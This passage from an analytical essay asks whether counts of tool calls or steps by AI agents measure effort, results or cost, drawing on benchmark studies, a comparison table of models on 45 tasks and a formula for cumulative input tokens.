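An agent can also make thousands of calls without improving its score. Haklay and colleagues built an agent to study language models. It made 6,382 calls in total, but it matched human researchers' explanations only about as well as a version that made no calls and received the results in advance.

The calls mainly let the agent choose what to test next. For example, it checked whether a component that seemed to track people in a sentence also tracked a company and its client.

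The scoring gave no credit for such checks because it compared only the final explanations with published ones, which may be wrong. One earlier paper described a component as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then looked at 150 passages and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

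The extra calls may therefore have had some value that the main score missed. However, the agent had no clear advantage on another score that didn't rely on published explanations. For this score, the researchers swapped the weights of components and measured how much the language model's predictions changed. If a system has correctly grouped components that do the same job, swapping two from the same group should barely change the predictions. On average, the agent's groupings were better than those of the version without calls in two of five tasks and slightly worse in the other three.

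### Newer and stronger models

If newer models solve the same tasks with fewer calls, the count will tend to fall as agents improve. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) offers some support for this. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT-5 in the same harness. For cybersecurity tasks, they also reused results from a similar set-up that tested a different set of models.

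On four of six benchmarks, including both software engineering benchmarks, newer models generated fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. The other two, which tested advanced mathematics and expert knowledge, showed no clear change. The four reductions remained when the researchers looked only at tasks that every model could solve.

McFadyen and colleagues measured tokens, so newer models may have made just as many calls but written less around each one. Newer models also solved harder tasks, which may need longer runs. A company whose users move to those tasks could see its average calls per turn rise even if each old task now takes fewer calls.

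*Coherence Collapse* (2026) counts calls, but it compares different models instead of successive generations. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 averaged 30.7 calls per task. Qwen3-Coder averaged 50.5 in its 30-billion-parameter version and 50.3 in its 480-billion-parameter version, so even a large increase in size doesn't necessarily change how many calls a model makes.

Liu and Han provide a more recent comparison, with all the models working on the same 45 difficult tasks in Claude Code:

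| Model | Steps per task | Tasks solved, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32–39 | 35–36 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 88 | 19–22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 104 | 21–23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | about 104 | 10–11 |

(The step figures are medians for Opus and Qwen and means for the other two.)

Opus, the strongest model, took well under half as many steps as any of the others. DeepSeek and Qwen took about the same number of steps, but DeepSeek solved twice as many tasks. Using step count to measure how much these models got done would rank Opus last.

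Stronger models don't always make fewer calls. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about how real software behaves, many of which they could answer properly only by running the program. In the same harness, the models that answered best generally ran code more often, and the weaker ones may have stopped too soon.

In one example, users of an email-forwarding service sometimes received replies meant for someone else, and the agent had to explain why. Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code. GPT-5.4 set up a database, created two contacts with the same address and sent four test replies, which reproduced the fault. GPT-5.4 still failed the task because the question also required a test in which no contact matched. Both attempts count as failures in a pass rate, although GPT-5.4 did much more useful work.

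A change of model can therefore make trends in the count as hard to interpret as a change of tools does. If the new model needs fewer calls for the same job, users can give it larger jobs while the average number of calls per turn stays the same.

### Effort and cost within one product

Someone who uses the count could reply that it may still be a reasonable guide to effort or cost for similar tasks in one product, even if it doesn't measure results.

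In Balepur and colleagues' generated tasks, agents using the same harness on the same kind of task usually made more reading and analysing calls when there was more code to understand. This supports the link between calls and effort. If a team's bug fixes go from 20 calls to 40 with the same model and tools, the bugs have probably become harder to find, although the agent may also be getting stuck more often.

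The link with cost comes from the growing prompt, since each step sends the whole conversation again. If the first query contains *P* tokens and each step adds *h*, then over *s* steps the model receives this many input tokens in total:

$$sP + h\,\frac{s(s-1)}{2}$$

When Liu and Han ran GLM-5.3-Flash in Claude Code, the first query contained about 17,100 tokens and each step typically added about 940. If each step resent the full history, doubling the number of steps from 44 to 88 would roughly triple the total input, from about 1.6 million tokens to about 5.1 million.

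The bill also depends on prices. Most of the input repeats text the model has already processed, and vendors charge less for it. GLM's vendor charges about 29% of the normal price for repeated input and DeepSeek's charges about 3%, so long runs are relatively cheaper with DeepSeek.

The same number of steps can also cost different amounts depending on a product's settings. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5 took 26 steps per task both in Claude Code without the shell and in the year-old release. The average cost per task was $1.86 without the shell but $0.73 in the year-old release, where the model produced much less text because extended thinking was off.

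Companies can see their own bills, so they have little need to estimate costs from call counts. Call counts are more useful to outside researchers whose logs list tool calls but not tokens. These researchers would need to know the model and its thinking settings before concluding that a longer run cost more.
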